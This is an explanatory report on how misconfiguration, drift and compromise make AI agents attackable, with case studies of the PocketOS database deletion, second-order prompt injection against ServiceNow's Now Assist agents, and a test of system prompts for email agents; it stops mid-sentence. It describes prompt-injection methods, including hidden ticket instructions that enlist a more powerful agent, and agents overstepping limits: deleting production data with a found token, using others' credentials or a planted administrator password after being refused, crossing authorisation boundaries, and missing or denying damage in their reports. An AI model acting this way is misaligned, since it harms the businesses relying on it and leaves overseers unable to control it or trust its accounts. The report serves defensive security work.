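# How misconfiguration, drift and compromise of AI agents open routes for attack

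## What an AI agent is and the three ways it can fail

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses which tools to call and acts on the results. A chatbot returns text and leaves a person to decide what to do with it, but an agent can send the email, change the file or approve the payment itself. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines agents similarly, as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding" software that gives the model tools for a range of discretionary actions. Organisations can run agents with little or no human oversight.

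An agent needs access to other systems in order to act, and this access makes its faults a security matter. An agent with access to a company's accounts can move money or delete records by mistake, whereas a chatbot's error misinforms a reader. Anyone who gains influence over the agent can also use some of its access. The range of actions agents can take is growing. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, and the share of tools that take actions rose over that period. These tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools that other people publish.

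### One task, from request to result

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for a user's own computer, handles a task. Suppose the user asks for an architecture diagram in the README, the file that introduces a software project. The agent program first assembles a prompt, the text it will send to the model. The prompt includes standing instructions, a list of the available tools with a description of each, and a note on which folders the agent may change and when it must ask permission. Any instructions the user has saved and the name of the current folder are also included, and the request for the diagram comes last. Each message has a role that indicates how much weight its content should have. In falling order of priority, the roles are system, developer, user and assistant.

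The model returns either a finished reply or a tool call, which is a structured request for the program to do something. For the diagram, it returns a tool call for the contents of the README. The program opens the file, since the model cannot, then adds the contents to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. This cycle can run to hundreds of tool calls before the model returns a finished reply telling the user that the diagram is in place.

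By that point the text of the README is in the same prompt as the user's request and OpenAI's instructions. All of it has to fit in the context window, the amount of text a model can consider at once, and when a conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. Codex runs its own command-line tool in a sandbox, which restricts the files and network connections a program can reach. The sandbox does not cover tools from MCP servers, which have to enforce their own limits. Those servers can also change the list of tools they offer mid-conversation.

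An agent that handles invoices or customer accounts usually also needs memory and credentials. Memory is text that the agent stores and reads again later, often in a different session. A credential, or token, is a secret that proves identity to a service and carries a set of permissions. Codex would need one to publish the new README to a shared repository. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the attack surface (all the places where an attacker can try to get in) grows with the product of such additions rather than their sum. This is more a figure of speech than a measurement, but the paper gives the example of an agent that has both a file reader and an email sender. Such an agent can send private files out of the company, although each tool is harmless alone.

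Surapani and colleagues point out that a single task may involve four separate parties: the user who requests it, the model that selects an action, the program that holds the credentials and the service that receives the request. A service that checks only the credential can confirm which agent is calling, but not whom the agent is acting for.

### Misconfiguration, drift and compromise

When an agent does something it should not, it is usually because someone set it up wrongly, something has changed since it was approved, or someone else is steering it.

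Misconfiguration means settings, permissions or defaults that let an agent do more than its task needs. The Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom give two examples in their 2026 guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*: a calendar bot that can read everybody's meetings, not just those of the person asking, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. The agencies call this excess access "privilege compromise", which can mislead because it may involve no outsider. An agent can hold too much access for months without incident. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Raouf, 2026) also distinguishes misconfiguration from compromise in security testing generally. It treats a misconfiguration as a compromise only if a tester can connect it to a path an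 attacker could take and to a resulting harm.

Drift is a change, after approval, in an agent's behaviour or in the instructions, memory, model or tools that shape it. Editing one line of a system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives the model, can change what an agent does. *KYA* (2026), which proposes a way to track such edits, notes that ordinary monitoring of behaviour does not record them. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) uses the term "agentic authority drift" for cases in which the agent's powers grow while the model and application code stay the same, for example when someone adds a tool that can write as well as read, expands what a credential allows, or removes an approval step.

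An agent's behaviour can also drift while its settings stay the same. For *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built 648 test tasks, each with a permitted route that suffices and a tempting shortcut that crosses an authorisation boundary. In their example, a user asks for a follow-up email, and the contact record already in the prompt contains enough to write it. The drifting agent also queries private customer records and searches a manager's mailbox to write a richer draft, although no attacker is involved. Among the 13 models, those that completed at least nine tasks in ten crossed a boundary in 43% to 61% of runs. These crossings were usually avoidable, since 86% of the analysed tasks had at least one run that succeeded without crossing a boundary.

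Because the researchers planted the shortcuts, these rates measure how models respond to an opportunity, not how often agents overreach in ordinary use. A low rate does not prove restraint either. Llama 4 Maverick crossed a boundary in 3% of runs, but it completed only 27% of the tasks. Cao and colleagues treat this kind of drift as separate from excessive standing access because the overreach emerges during the task. The two problems overlap more than this suggests, since policy and professional norms define the boundaries in these tests, and the tools for crossing them work. A technical block on the manager's mailbox would have stopped the search whatever the model requested.

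An agent is compromised when an outsider controls its instructions, components or credentials. The familiar form is credential theft, which the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn is easier when keys are static or shared by several agents. But an attacker may not need to steal a password or breach a server. Allahbakhsh and colleagues describe an assistant that sorts security alerts for a company's analysts. An attacker plants instructions in material that the assistant later retrieves, and the assistant then marks a serious incident as minor, so no analyst sees the incident.

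An agent's action alone seldom shows which failure caused it. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) examines all 45 attack tasks in two standard test suites, AgentDojo and WASP, and gives for each a plausible situation in which a legitimate user would ask for the same thing. For example, WASP treats adding an outsider to a software project as its owner as an attack, but a user might request this when a co-founder joins. One of the paper's researchers devised these situations, but a single plausible case per task is enough to support the argument that a filter looking only at the requested action cannot separate attacks from legitimate requests. An investigator has to find out where the instruction came from and what the agent's approved task was.

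NIST groups the risks differently. Its notice lists attacks on models through hostile data, models with planted backdoors, and models that behave harmfully even though nobody has tampered with them. The first two are forms of compromise, and the third will often be drift. Misconfiguration has no category of its own because the notice focuses on risks that arise from the model itself.

### How a fault becomes a route for attack

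An attack pathway is a sequence of reachable steps from something an attacker can influence to something of value. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, draws these pathways as graphs. In one, an attacker controls a web page, the agent reads the page, the model issues a harmful tool command, and a system file changes. A defender can stop the attack by blocking any one of these steps, so a fault matters most when it supplies a missing step.

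The first step is often prompt injection, in which someone places text in data an agent reads, written so that the model treats it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who might hide a sentence in a CV telling the recruiter's AI system to approve the candidate for interview. SQL injection is an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent it because a database engine handles commands and data differently and can keep them separate. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. David C therefore thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection, and advises designers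 to limit what a successful attack can do.

A confused deputy is a trusted program that someone with fewer rights induces to use its own rights for them. *LLM agents security duality* (2026) traces the idea to a 1988 paper by Hardy. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives a simple example in which an employee without access to the personnel database asks an agent that has access for a list of all salaries, and the agent supplies it. The employee is a genuine user who asks openly, so no hidden text is involved. In the CV example, the person with fewer rights is the applicant, who never speaks to the system directly. Siu and colleagues accordingly describe prompt injection through outside content as the confused deputy problem in agent form.

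Least privilege, from a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, is the rule that an agent gets only the access its current task needs, and only for as long as the task needs it. Under this rule, a calendar agent can read the meetings of the person who asked, but only while it is arranging the appointment. The rule limits the blast radius, which is everything that one failure or stolen credential can affect. An attacker who takes over an email assistant can reach a single inbox if that is all the assistant has access to, but the whole organisation's mail if the assistant can write to any inbox. The same problem arises when agents delegate work to other agents. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) lists among its threats a compromised sub-agent whose excessive authority lets the damage spread beyond its own task.

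An attack route often involves more than one kind of failure. A wrong setting can let an attacker in. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that when a system checks permissions only at start-up, an attacker can later exploit an outdated approval. An attacker can also cause drift on purpose. Siu and colleagues describe a poisoned record that enters an agent's memory at one step and is retrieved at a later one, when the agent treats it as authoritative. By then the attacker may be gone, and an operator sees only that the agent's behaviour has changed. Drift can also become misconfiguration, as when someone widens a credential's access for one urgent job and the wider access stays in place afterwards.

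### The procurement agent

The joint government guidance describes an invented scenario in which all of this happens to one organisation that uses an agent to approve purchases and correspond with suppliers. The table lists the steps of the scenario in order, with the failure introduced at each one.

| What happens | Failure | Why it counts |
|---|---|---|
| To reduce friction, the organisation gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contract repositories. | Misconfiguration | The agent can do far more than any single purchase requires. |
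| The organisation evaluates these permissions only at initial deployment. | Misconfiguration | Nobody will notice if the access later stops being appropriate. |
| Over time, other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's outputs and trust its actions. | Drift | The agent's influence grows without a new approval. |
| A malicious actor compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and inherits the agent's privileges. | Compromise | An outsider now controls one of the agent's components. |
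| Through carefully crafted requests, the actor gets contracts modified and payments approved, and no alert sounds. | Compromise, by way of a confused deputy | The agent uses its own rights for someone who has none. |
| The audit logs show a trusted agent at work. | No new failure | The earlier failures now delay detection. |

The third row is the most debatable, because the agencies do not call it drift and nothing inside the procurement agent has changed. The rest of the system has come to depend on that agent more, and no one reviewed the change. Such dependence develops easily with language models because, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), developers generally do not train them to question the authority of whoever prompts them, so they treat a request from another agent as a sanctioned instruction. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent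 LLM pipelines* (2026) describes how a compromised agent with few rights can then send a forged message that an agent with more rights acts on. In the procurement scenario, the attacker starts in a better position, inside an agent that the others already trust.

"Low-risk" describes the tool's own function, not what it connects to. A reviewer who looked at the tool in isolation could reasonably have approved it. The risk came from the pathway from the tool through the agent to the payment system, most of which the organisation had built before the attack. If the agent had only been allowed to read contracts and draft replies, the same takeover might have exposed confidential terms, but it could not have released a payment. Because the agent had a valid right to approve payments, a fresh permission check before each payment would have helped only if it also considered where the request came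 from.

The logs have the same weakness. Each entry is accurate, because the procurement agent did approve the payment under its own identity and credential. An investigator needs a record of what Surapani and colleagues call the delegation chain, showing whose authority the agent was exercising and for what task. Without that record, a fraudulent approval looks the same as the agent's ordinary work, and nobody may look for an intruder until a supplier or an accountant notices missing money.

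## A token with too much power: the PocketOS deletion, April 2026

PocketOS makes reservation, payment and vehicle-tracking software for rental businesses, mainly car rental firms. In April 2026, an AI coding agent was working on a task in staging, the copy of the system kept for testing, when it deleted the live production database that the company's customers relied on. The agent was part of the code editor Cursor and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS kept its data with the cloud provider Railway. No outsider took part, so the incident shows the damage an agent can do with only the permissions available to it.

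### Nine seconds

Most of the public account comes from the founder, Jer Crane, who published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* a day later. According to Crane, the agent ran into a credential mismatch and, without asking anyone, set out to fix it by deleting a volume, Railway's name for the disk where a service keeps its data. The deletion required a token, so the agent searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task.

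Crane had created that token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses people use to reach a service. It also worked for every other operation in Railway's API, the interface programs use to send Railway requests. The agent sent a single request, and within nine seconds the production volume and the backups inside it were gone.

Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, which was quick for a person but far too late to prevent the deletion. The newest backup PocketOS could find was three months old. The next morning, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those firms rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data.

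Sources differ on the date of the deletion, but 24 April is better supported than 25 April. Crane describes a Friday afternoon, the day after a Railway announcement of 23 April, and the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page also gives 24 April. A blog post by wowhow, *AI Agent Deleted Startup Database in 9 Seconds*, gives 25 April, the day Crane was writing about the aftermath. The OECD's incident monitor, in *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), mentions a 30-hour outage. In Crane's post, 30 hours is how long PocketOS had waited for an answer from Railway, and by then its customers were working again from the old backup.

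### Railway's account and the recovery

Railway confirmed the central facts. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on the company's blog, Mahmoud Abdelwahab wrote that the agent had found a long-lived token on the user's machine and that the API had carried out the deletion immediately. Customers who deleted a volume through the dashboard, Railway's website for managing services, already had 48 hours to reverse the deletion, but those who used the API did not.

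The post also announced that Railway had recovered the database and that PocketOS was running again with all its data. The data came from a copy that Crane did not know about and the agent could not reach, but how Railway recovered it is less clear. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer, including those who never set up backups of their own. Abdelwahab also says that the deletion had made the customer's ordinary backups look unavailable in the dashboard, which suggests that some of them may have survived where Crane could not see them. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, say the data was recovered from the provider's own backups.

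Crane wrote that every Railway token is effectively "root", with an administrator's unlimited rights. Abdelwahab replied that Railway offers narrower options. An account token covers everything a customer has, a workspace token covers one team's area, and a project token covers a single project and can be restricted to one environment, such as staging. Users can also grant individual permissions to outside applications. PocketOS had an account token, the broadest kind, and Abdelwahab concedes that the page for creating tokens did not make the right choice obvious.

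So Crane was wrong that no narrower token existed, but the complaint was partly justified. Going by Abdelwahab's descriptions, the account, workspace and project tokens differ in where they work, but none is limited to one kind of operation. Crane needed a token that could only change domains. If those domains belonged to production services, even a token restricted to the production environment could have deleted the production volume.

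Railway changed the API so that every deletion now waits 48 hours, and it delayed the deletion of backups as well. It also promised to review how customers choose a token's scope.

### The agent's "confession"

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent for an explanation and got a reply that the post calls a confession. According to the reply, the agent had guessed that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging, and had not checked whether the volume was shared between environments or read Railway's documentation.

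Railway confirmed the deletion and the token's scope, but the agent's supposed reasons depend on this text. A model asked to explain an earlier action composes a plausible explanation from the conversation so far, and that explanation may not match what caused the action. Crane's post reproduces the request that deleted the volume, but not the log of the agent's session, which would show what the agent opened and in what order. It therefore remains unconfirmed whether the agent mistook a production volume for a staging one.

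Agents' accounts of their own damage can be unreliable even on points that are easy to check. Kaya and colleagues gave agents built on six small open models database tasks that contained hazards, then compared each agent's final report with the database itself. Of 739 damaging trials with the four main models, at least 20% ended without a usable account, mostly because the agent ran out of turns before writing one. In at least 4% of the 616 written reports, agents missed or denied the damage. The researchers advise operators to decide what to restore by comparing the data before and after an incident, not by relying on the agent's report.

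The confession also quotes one of the agent's standing rules, which forbade destructive git commands unless the user asked for them. Git is a tool for tracking changes to code, and the quoted rule did not mention deleting a cloud volume, which is not a git command. A sensible reader would still extend the rule to cover the deletion, as the confession does. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim*, a paper on insuring losses caused by AI, says the agent had reportedly been told to stay out of production (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). It argues that even a clear instruction does not act as a boundary if the agent's tools and credentials still let it carry out the forbidden action.

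### The conditions that had to hold together

If PocketOS and Railway had set up any of several things differently, the agent's decision to delete a volume would have caused a smaller loss or none at all.

| Condition in April 2026 | Without this condition | Prevented or limited? |
|---|---|---|
| A token made for managing domains was valid for any operation. | Railway would have refused the request to delete a volume. | Prevented |
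| One token worked in both staging and production. | An agent with only a staging token could have destroyed test data at most. | Prevented, provided no production token was within the agent's reach |
| The API asked for no confirmation. | A person would have had to approve the deletion of a production volume. | Prevented, provided the person noticed what it was and the agent could not answer instead |
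| The API deleted the volume at once. | PocketOS would have had 48 hours to cancel. | Limited, probably to an interruption |
| The backups were in the volume they protected. | PocketOS could have restored a recent copy itself. | Limited to the downtime and any data newer than the copy |

Railway offered separate environments for staging and production, which Abdelwahab presents as a way to keep an action in one from reaching the other. But an account token covers both, so the agent had access to production even though PocketOS kept it separate from staging.

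The API did not require confirmation because companies also use it for automated scripts that deploy software at any hour, and a script cannot wait for someone to click a button. Crane asks for a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, and suggests typing the volume's name or approving the deletion by text message or email. An agent can type a name as easily as it can send the request, but a message to a person's phone would stop an agent that cannot read that phone's messages.

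The agent also had to be able to find the token. In *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a thread sungkhum started on Railway's forum, one customer remarked that anyone who does not leave a production key in a random file should be fine. That is good advice, but it relies on every employee remembering it for every file. Crane says PocketOS would never have stored the token if it had known what the token could do.

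### Why an accident reveals a route for attack

An attacker who wanted to destroy PocketOS's data would have needed most of what the agent used. The token was on the machine and gave access to the whole account, the API carried out the delete request immediately, and the only recent backups that Crane knew of were in the same volume as the data. The accident showed that these weaknesses together were enough to destroy the data, but not that an outsider could have gained use of the token. Nothing in Crane's post suggests that the agent had read hostile text.

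An outsider could have triggered the same deletion through prompt injection. The request to Railway would have been identical, and Railway's API checked only whether the token was valid. Leung and colleagues therefore treat prompt injection and an agent's own error as causes of the same kind of loss, as long as the damage comes through the company's own AI system.

The experiment by Kaya and colleagues shows that the same permission can enable both accidents and attacks. They planted a support note instructing automated assistants to delete every cancelled order. On PostgreSQL, a widely used database, agents with the default permissions permanently destroyed original records in 21 of 432 trials. In 11 of those trials the agents were obeying the note, and in the rest they made mistakes during tasks such as freeing disk space. The total was again 21 with the recommended restricted permissions,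 because these still let agents delete rows.

A thief with the token would not have needed the agent. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) describes a later attack of this kind on Railway itself. On 20 October 2026 an attacker partly escaped the isolation around a software build and stole a credential that Railway's build servers used. Railway had meant the credential only for completing builds, but an internal task scheduler also accepted it. The attacker could then read records of other builds, including some of the secrets customers had supplied to them. The first alert came six and a half hours after the theft. In all, the attacker decrypted stored settings from as many as 1.85% of customer workspaces, or about 100,000.

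The build credential in that breach, like Crane's domain token, gave access to more than its intended job required. The cases differ in most other respects, and no customer's agent caused the breach. Railway believes the attacker wanted to get keys to AI services and sell them, and a 48-hour wait before deletion does not protect against someone who only copies data.

### The model or the permissions

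There is a real case for blaming the model. Nobody had asked for a deletion or given the agent the token, and a careful engineer who hit a login problem in staging would have asked a colleague. Anthropic also knew that the model sometimes behaved this way. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a safety report from February, describes an employee asking the model to submit a code change on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model was not logged in. It found a misplaced token, recognized that the token was someone else's, and used it anyway. In another case, it found a Slack token and used it to post in a public channel from a user's account.

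According to the same document, however, Anthropic tested the model in more than a hundred realistic coding scenarios, including some that involved deleting data volumes, and found it more cautious about destructive actions than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5. Crane had also written safety rules for the project and had deliberately paid for what was, according to the post, the best model on the market, so buying a better one was not an option at the time.

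Newer models may be more restrained. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, was less likely to escape sandboxes in controlled tests (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*). The remaining risk is still a concern when one mistake can erase a company's records.

Models also varied in the database experiment. Kaya and colleagues planted an administrator's password in a table and restricted the agents' own rights. The password came up in 106 of the main trials, and in 24 of them the agent used it, usually after the database had refused a request. One model, Qwen3.5-9B, accounted for 20 of the 24. In most of these cases the agent was trying to finish its assigned task, which its own account did not have permission to do. The researchers tested small models, not Claude or any commercial agent, so the rates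 are weak evidence about Cursor. The sequence still resembles Crane's account, in which the agent met an obstacle, looked for a stronger credential and used it.

Crane also blames Cursor, whose documentation advertises guardrails that can stop an agent from destroying a production environment. In its post, Railway puts more of the blame on the agent, saying it bypassed existing protections by using an old part of the API. That account is generous to Railway, since the API was open to any customer's program and carried out the request as designed.

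The model made the mistake, but its permissions determined how much it could destroy, and they are the better place to start repairs. A narrower token limits the damage that a confused agent, a manipulated agent or a thief can do, while a more cautious model does nothing to stop a thief. The model's judgement matters most for the actions its token still allows. An agent that cleans up old orders, for example, needs permission to delete orders, and the model has to judge which ones are old.

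### Defences that match the failure

A narrowly scoped token deals with the fault that made the deletion possible. Ideally, the token is limited by operation, environment and resource, so that a program managing domains can change domains for one service and nothing else. It should also expire soon, because anything that reads a file can use a token left there months earlier. Railway's own MCP server does part of this. The user signs in through a browser and picks the projects an agent may manage, and the server issues short-lived tokens without leaving any on disk. Abdelwahab writes that the server's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue, but that holds only for an agent that stays within those tools, and the agent at PocketOS used a token it found on disk.

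A separate production account helps when a token has broader access than anyone thought. If PocketOS had kept production in its own account, a staging token with account-wide access would have reached only test data. This works only if the production account's credentials are also on a different machine, or at least outside the files the agent can read. Otherwise, an agent searching for a stronger token may find the production one.

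Delayed deletion gives owners time to undo bad requests that get through. In Railway's version, which Abdelwahab describes in an engineering post, a delete request marks the volume as scheduled for deletion and calculates when to remove it. Nobody, including Railway's staff, can shorten the 48-hour delay, according to a reply from Railway in the forum thread *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026). An attacker with a stolen token therefore cannot speed up the deletion either. Railway also emails the owner a link for restoring the volume, so an owner who did not request the deletion can learn of it in time to undo it.

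The delay causes minor confusion. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon had kept repeating deletions because the volumes still appeared in the list, and reported this as a fault. An agent that checks its work against the same list could also keep repeating deletions.

Apache Cassandra, one of the databases in Kaya and colleagues' experiment, has a built-in undo for some deletions. By default, it takes a snapshot before anyone empties or drops a table. With default permissions, agents destroyed protected records in 62 of 432 trials. The researchers recovered the records every time, though they ran the recovery within seconds of the mistake. In a separate set of trials with restricted permissions, one loss was permanent because the agent had overwritten the data with an update, and Cassandra takes no snapshot before an update. A company therefore also needs backups to recover overwritten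 data.

Those backups have to be somewhere the agent's credentials do not work. Under default permissions, 392 trials in the experiment ended in permanent loss, and in 215 of them the agent had destroyed only a backup copy stored beside the original table. Many of those agents were following instructions, because one task told them to remove everything not on a list, and the list omitted the backup. When the researchers used a script to run a fixed set of mistakes on four common databases, standard backups kept out of reach restored every protected record. In two earlier incidents that Kaya and colleagues describe, recovery also depended on something the agent could not reach. The platform's own rollback restored the data that a Replit agent deleted in July 2025. In February 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of DataTalks.Club together with its automatic snapshots, and the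 data was recovered from a copy that Amazon's support staff held internally.

Railway has since made recovery easier for customers and their agents. Railway's *Changelog #0306* (2026), from September, announced a command that restores a database to an earlier moment as a separate service, keeping the damaged original for comparison. The same set of commands manages backups and their schedules, and Railway promotes it for use by both people and agents. A customer who gives an agent the login for these commands for routine work may also be giving it control over the backups, and would then need another copy under a different account.

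## Default settings that weaken security: ServiceNow's agents and a test of email agents

The founder of PocketOS had created the overpowered token, but a product can also arrive with risky settings already in place. ServiceNow sells software that large organisations use to run help desks and other internal services, and Now Assist is its set of AI features. In November 2025 Aaron Costello, then chief of security research for online business software at the security company AppOmni, described a weakness in Now Assist's default settings. A user with almost no rights could write text in a help-desk ticket that caused an agent with limited abilities to enlist a more powerful one.

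### How one agent could enlist another

Now Assist agents can hand work to each other even if no administrator has connected them in a workflow. This feature, called agent discovery, has three requirements, and AppOmni found that the defaults met all of them. The language model has to support discovery, and both available models did. The agents have to belong to the same team, and the platform grouped them automatically when someone deployed them to the same chat assistant. The agent receiving the work also has to be discoverable, and the platform made agents discoverable when they were published.

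Costello names ServiceNow's own Now LLM as the default model, while ServiceNow's *Now Assist AI agents reference* lists Azure OpenAI. The weakness is the same with either model, because both support discovery.

A component called the Orchestrator finds a suitable agent for each piece of work. According to ServiceNow's *Understand AI agents*, agents go back to the Orchestrator when they have difficulty. Withholding the tool for a harmful action from one agent may therefore not prevent the action, because the platform will look for another agent that has the tool.

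To test this, Costello put two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents in a channel that only an administrator could use. One reads and summarises incident tickets, and the other can read, create and update many kinds of records. Costello then created a user who could file tickets but not read other people's, and used that account to file a ticket whose description contained hidden instructions for any agent that read it. When the administrator had the first agent process the ticket, the second agent copied the contents of a restricted ticket into the new one, where the user could read them. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

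In other tests, AppOmni researcher Costello got agents to give a malicious user the administrator role and, where outgoing mail was available, to email data out of the system. He calls the method second-order prompt injection because the instruction comes from a stored record rather than the person using the agent.

### Whose permissions applied

By default, a Now Assist agent runs with the roles of the person who invoked it. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* explains that this person's identity passes from one agent to the next, so when one agent calls another, the platform checks the identity the first was running under. In Costello's test, this was the administrator's identity at every step. The administrator was entitled to use both agents, read the restricted ticket and edit the new one, so every check correctly passed. The agents were confused deputies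 because none of the checks covered who had written the instruction.

This default is sensible because an agent that borrows its user's roles cannot give employees more access than they already have. The alternative, which ServiceNow calls an "AI user", has the same roles whoever invokes it, so it can let employees do things they could not do themselves. But borrowed roles do not protect the user from whoever wrote the text the agent reads during a task. The risk is greatest when an administrator invokes the agent, because it then has the administrator's roles.

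ServiceNow confirmed to Costello that the behaviour was intended and updated its documentation to explain it more clearly, a response The Hacker News (2025) also reported. CyberScoop reported that in October 2025 the company fixed a separate vulnerability in its agent software, also discovered through AppOmni's research, and gave patches to customers who host the software themselves. ServiceNow regarded that vulnerability as a product defect, but discovery as a feature for customers to configure.

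AppOmni has a commercial interest in such warnings. On 19 November 2025, it announced a product that monitors ServiceNow's agents for attacks of this kind (AppOmni, 2025). That is a reason for caution about Costello's warning that organisations which do not examine their settings are "likely already at risk". Neither the post nor the press coverage gives the number of exposed customers. There is less reason to doubt the mechanism, which ServiceNow confirmed.

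### Where the chain can break

The attack needed a series of decisions, each resting on an assumption that is usually true.

| Step | Assumption | What can break the link |
|---|---|---|
| An agent reads a ticket from a user with few rights. | Anyone who may file a ticket may supply text to an agent. | Little, since reading tickets is the agent's job |
| The model follows an instruction in the ticket. | The text describes a problem and nothing more. | Prompt-injection protection, which failed in the test |
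| The Orchestrator finds a more powerful agent. | A published agent should be available to others. | No automatic discovery for that agent |
| The powerful agent accepts the work. | Agents in the same channel belong together. | Separate teams |
| The platform approves access to the records. | The administrator's identity reflects the administrator's wishes. | A shorter list of roles, if the action needs a role left off it |
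| The tool copies the restricted text. | A permitted action needs no further approval. | Supervised execution |

Supervised execution makes a tool wait until a person approves its action. AppOmni recommends it for every tool that can change records or send email, because the attack succeeds only when tools run without approval. The administrator still has to notice that a request to summarise one ticket has turned into a request to edit it with text from another. One system property can remove this protection by making all of an agent's tools autonomous if at least one of them is. ServiceNow turns the property off by default, so the common advice to disable it matters only where somebody has turned it on.

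People who approve hundreds of harmless actions may stop reading them. For its own agents, Microsoft recommends two to four weeks in review mode, followed by autonomy for the kinds of action that people consistently approve. It advises keeping review for production incidents and security alerts. Granting autonomy this way saves work, but a record of good proposals on ordinary input does not show what an agent would do after reading a hostile ticket.

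Separate teams keep an agent that reads outsiders' text away from agents that can change records. Costello presents this as a way to limit the damage, since a hijacked agent can still use everything within its own team. An administrator can also switch off discovery for a single agent. ServiceNow's *Managing AI agents in Assistant Designer* describes the switch as controlling whether the platform invokes the agent when it matches a user's words. An administrator who read only that could miss that the switch also affects requests from other agents. A broader setting stops the chat assistant from using any agents, which removes this route but also the benefit of having agents there.

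In December 2025, a few weeks after Costello's post, ServiceNow added another control, role masking, as a required part of setting up an agent, according to Chen, a ServiceNow employee. An agent that runs under its user's identity now gets only the user's roles that are on an approved list. With a short list, an agent working for an administrator could no longer hand out the administrator role. But role masking would probably not have stopped the copied ticket, because an agent that manages tickets needs a role that can read and edit them.

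### A test of wording

An administrator can set all of these controls without writing any instructions for the model, but much of an agent's configuration is ordinary prose. ServiceNow's *Build your agent* calls the prompt, which covers what the agent should do and must never do, "the most important configuration artifact".

Litvak (2026), in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, measured how much such prose can change an agent's security. Language models had to decide whether to follow or block the link in an email. Half of the 2,000 emails were phishing, meaning they tried to trick the reader into opening a harmful page, usually one that steals passwords. The phishing links came from public lists of real phishing sites, and a language model wrote the text around them. Litvak ran every email past 11 models with 10 different prompts, for a total of 220,000 decisions. The models included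 GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but none of the slower, more expensive models that reason at length. They had no tools and could only answer yes or no, so the experiment tested the judgement behind an email agent's action, not a working agent.

Six of the prompts ranged from cautious to permissive. The table gives the average error rates across all 11 models.

| Character of the prompt | Phishing let through | Legitimate email blocked |
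|---|---|---|
| Security first | 7% | 57% |
| Balanced | 30% | 30% |
| Appeal to workplace trust | 37% | 32% |
| Helpful | 40% | 36% |
| Bare instruction | 43% | 23% |
| Efficiency first | 55% | 26% |

The efficiency prompt described the model as an assistant to a busy boss and discouraged "excessive verification". It contained nothing malicious, and a company could easily write something similar. GPT-4o-mini, an older and cheaper OpenAI model, let through less than 1% of the phishing emails under the security prompt but 97% under the efficiency prompt.

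The security prompt stopped more phishing than the efficiency prompt but also blocked more legitimate email, and no company could use an assistant with either prompt's error rates. Suppose the average rates applied to a mailbox with 990 legitimate emails and 10 phishing ones. With the security prompt, the assistant would usually let through at most one phishing email, but it would block about 564 legitimate ones. With the efficiency prompt, it would let through five or six phishing emails and still block about 257 legitimate ones.

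Litvak attributes the differences to the system prompt, but the short message that accompanied each email also changed. The efficiency version, for instance, asked the model to handle the email efficiently. A separate test on two Gemini models varied the two texts independently. With a neutral message, a security-minded system prompt raised the share of phishing blocked from 52.8% to 98.5% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 45.1% to 97.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The system prompt was clearly the stronger influence. However, the test reported only the phishing blocked, so some of the gain may have come from the models blocking more email of every kind.

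Two warnings also did not always work better than one. Gemini 3 Flash blocked 85.7% of the phishing when both texts stressed security, less than when only the system prompt did.

### When the model follows the instruction

Litvak next replaced general caution with a specific test. One prompt asked the model to base its decision "primarily" on whether the link led to a site consistent with the sender's address. With it, GPT-4o-mini blocked 93.7% of the phishing emails and only 3.8% of the legitimate ones, far better than its results with the six general prompts.

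The improvement depended on the phishing emails failing the domain test. In 73 of them, the sender's address and the link used the same domain, and GPT-4o-mini blocked only 30% of these. Across all 11 models, 43% of the matched emails were blocked under the specific prompt, compared with 81% under the bare instruction, which did not mention domains. The models treated "primarily" in the specific prompt as if it meant "only". Litvak examined 281 of the longer answers in which a model let a matched email through, and 98% of them cited the match as evidence of safety. In about a tenth, the model noted something suspicious but let the email through anyway.

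The low rate of blocked legitimate email was partly due to the test set, in which 98.4% of legitimate emails had matching domains. Colleagues routinely send links to shared documents and video calls on other companies' sites. When Litvak tried 100 legitimate emails of that sort, GPT-4o-mini blocked 72.

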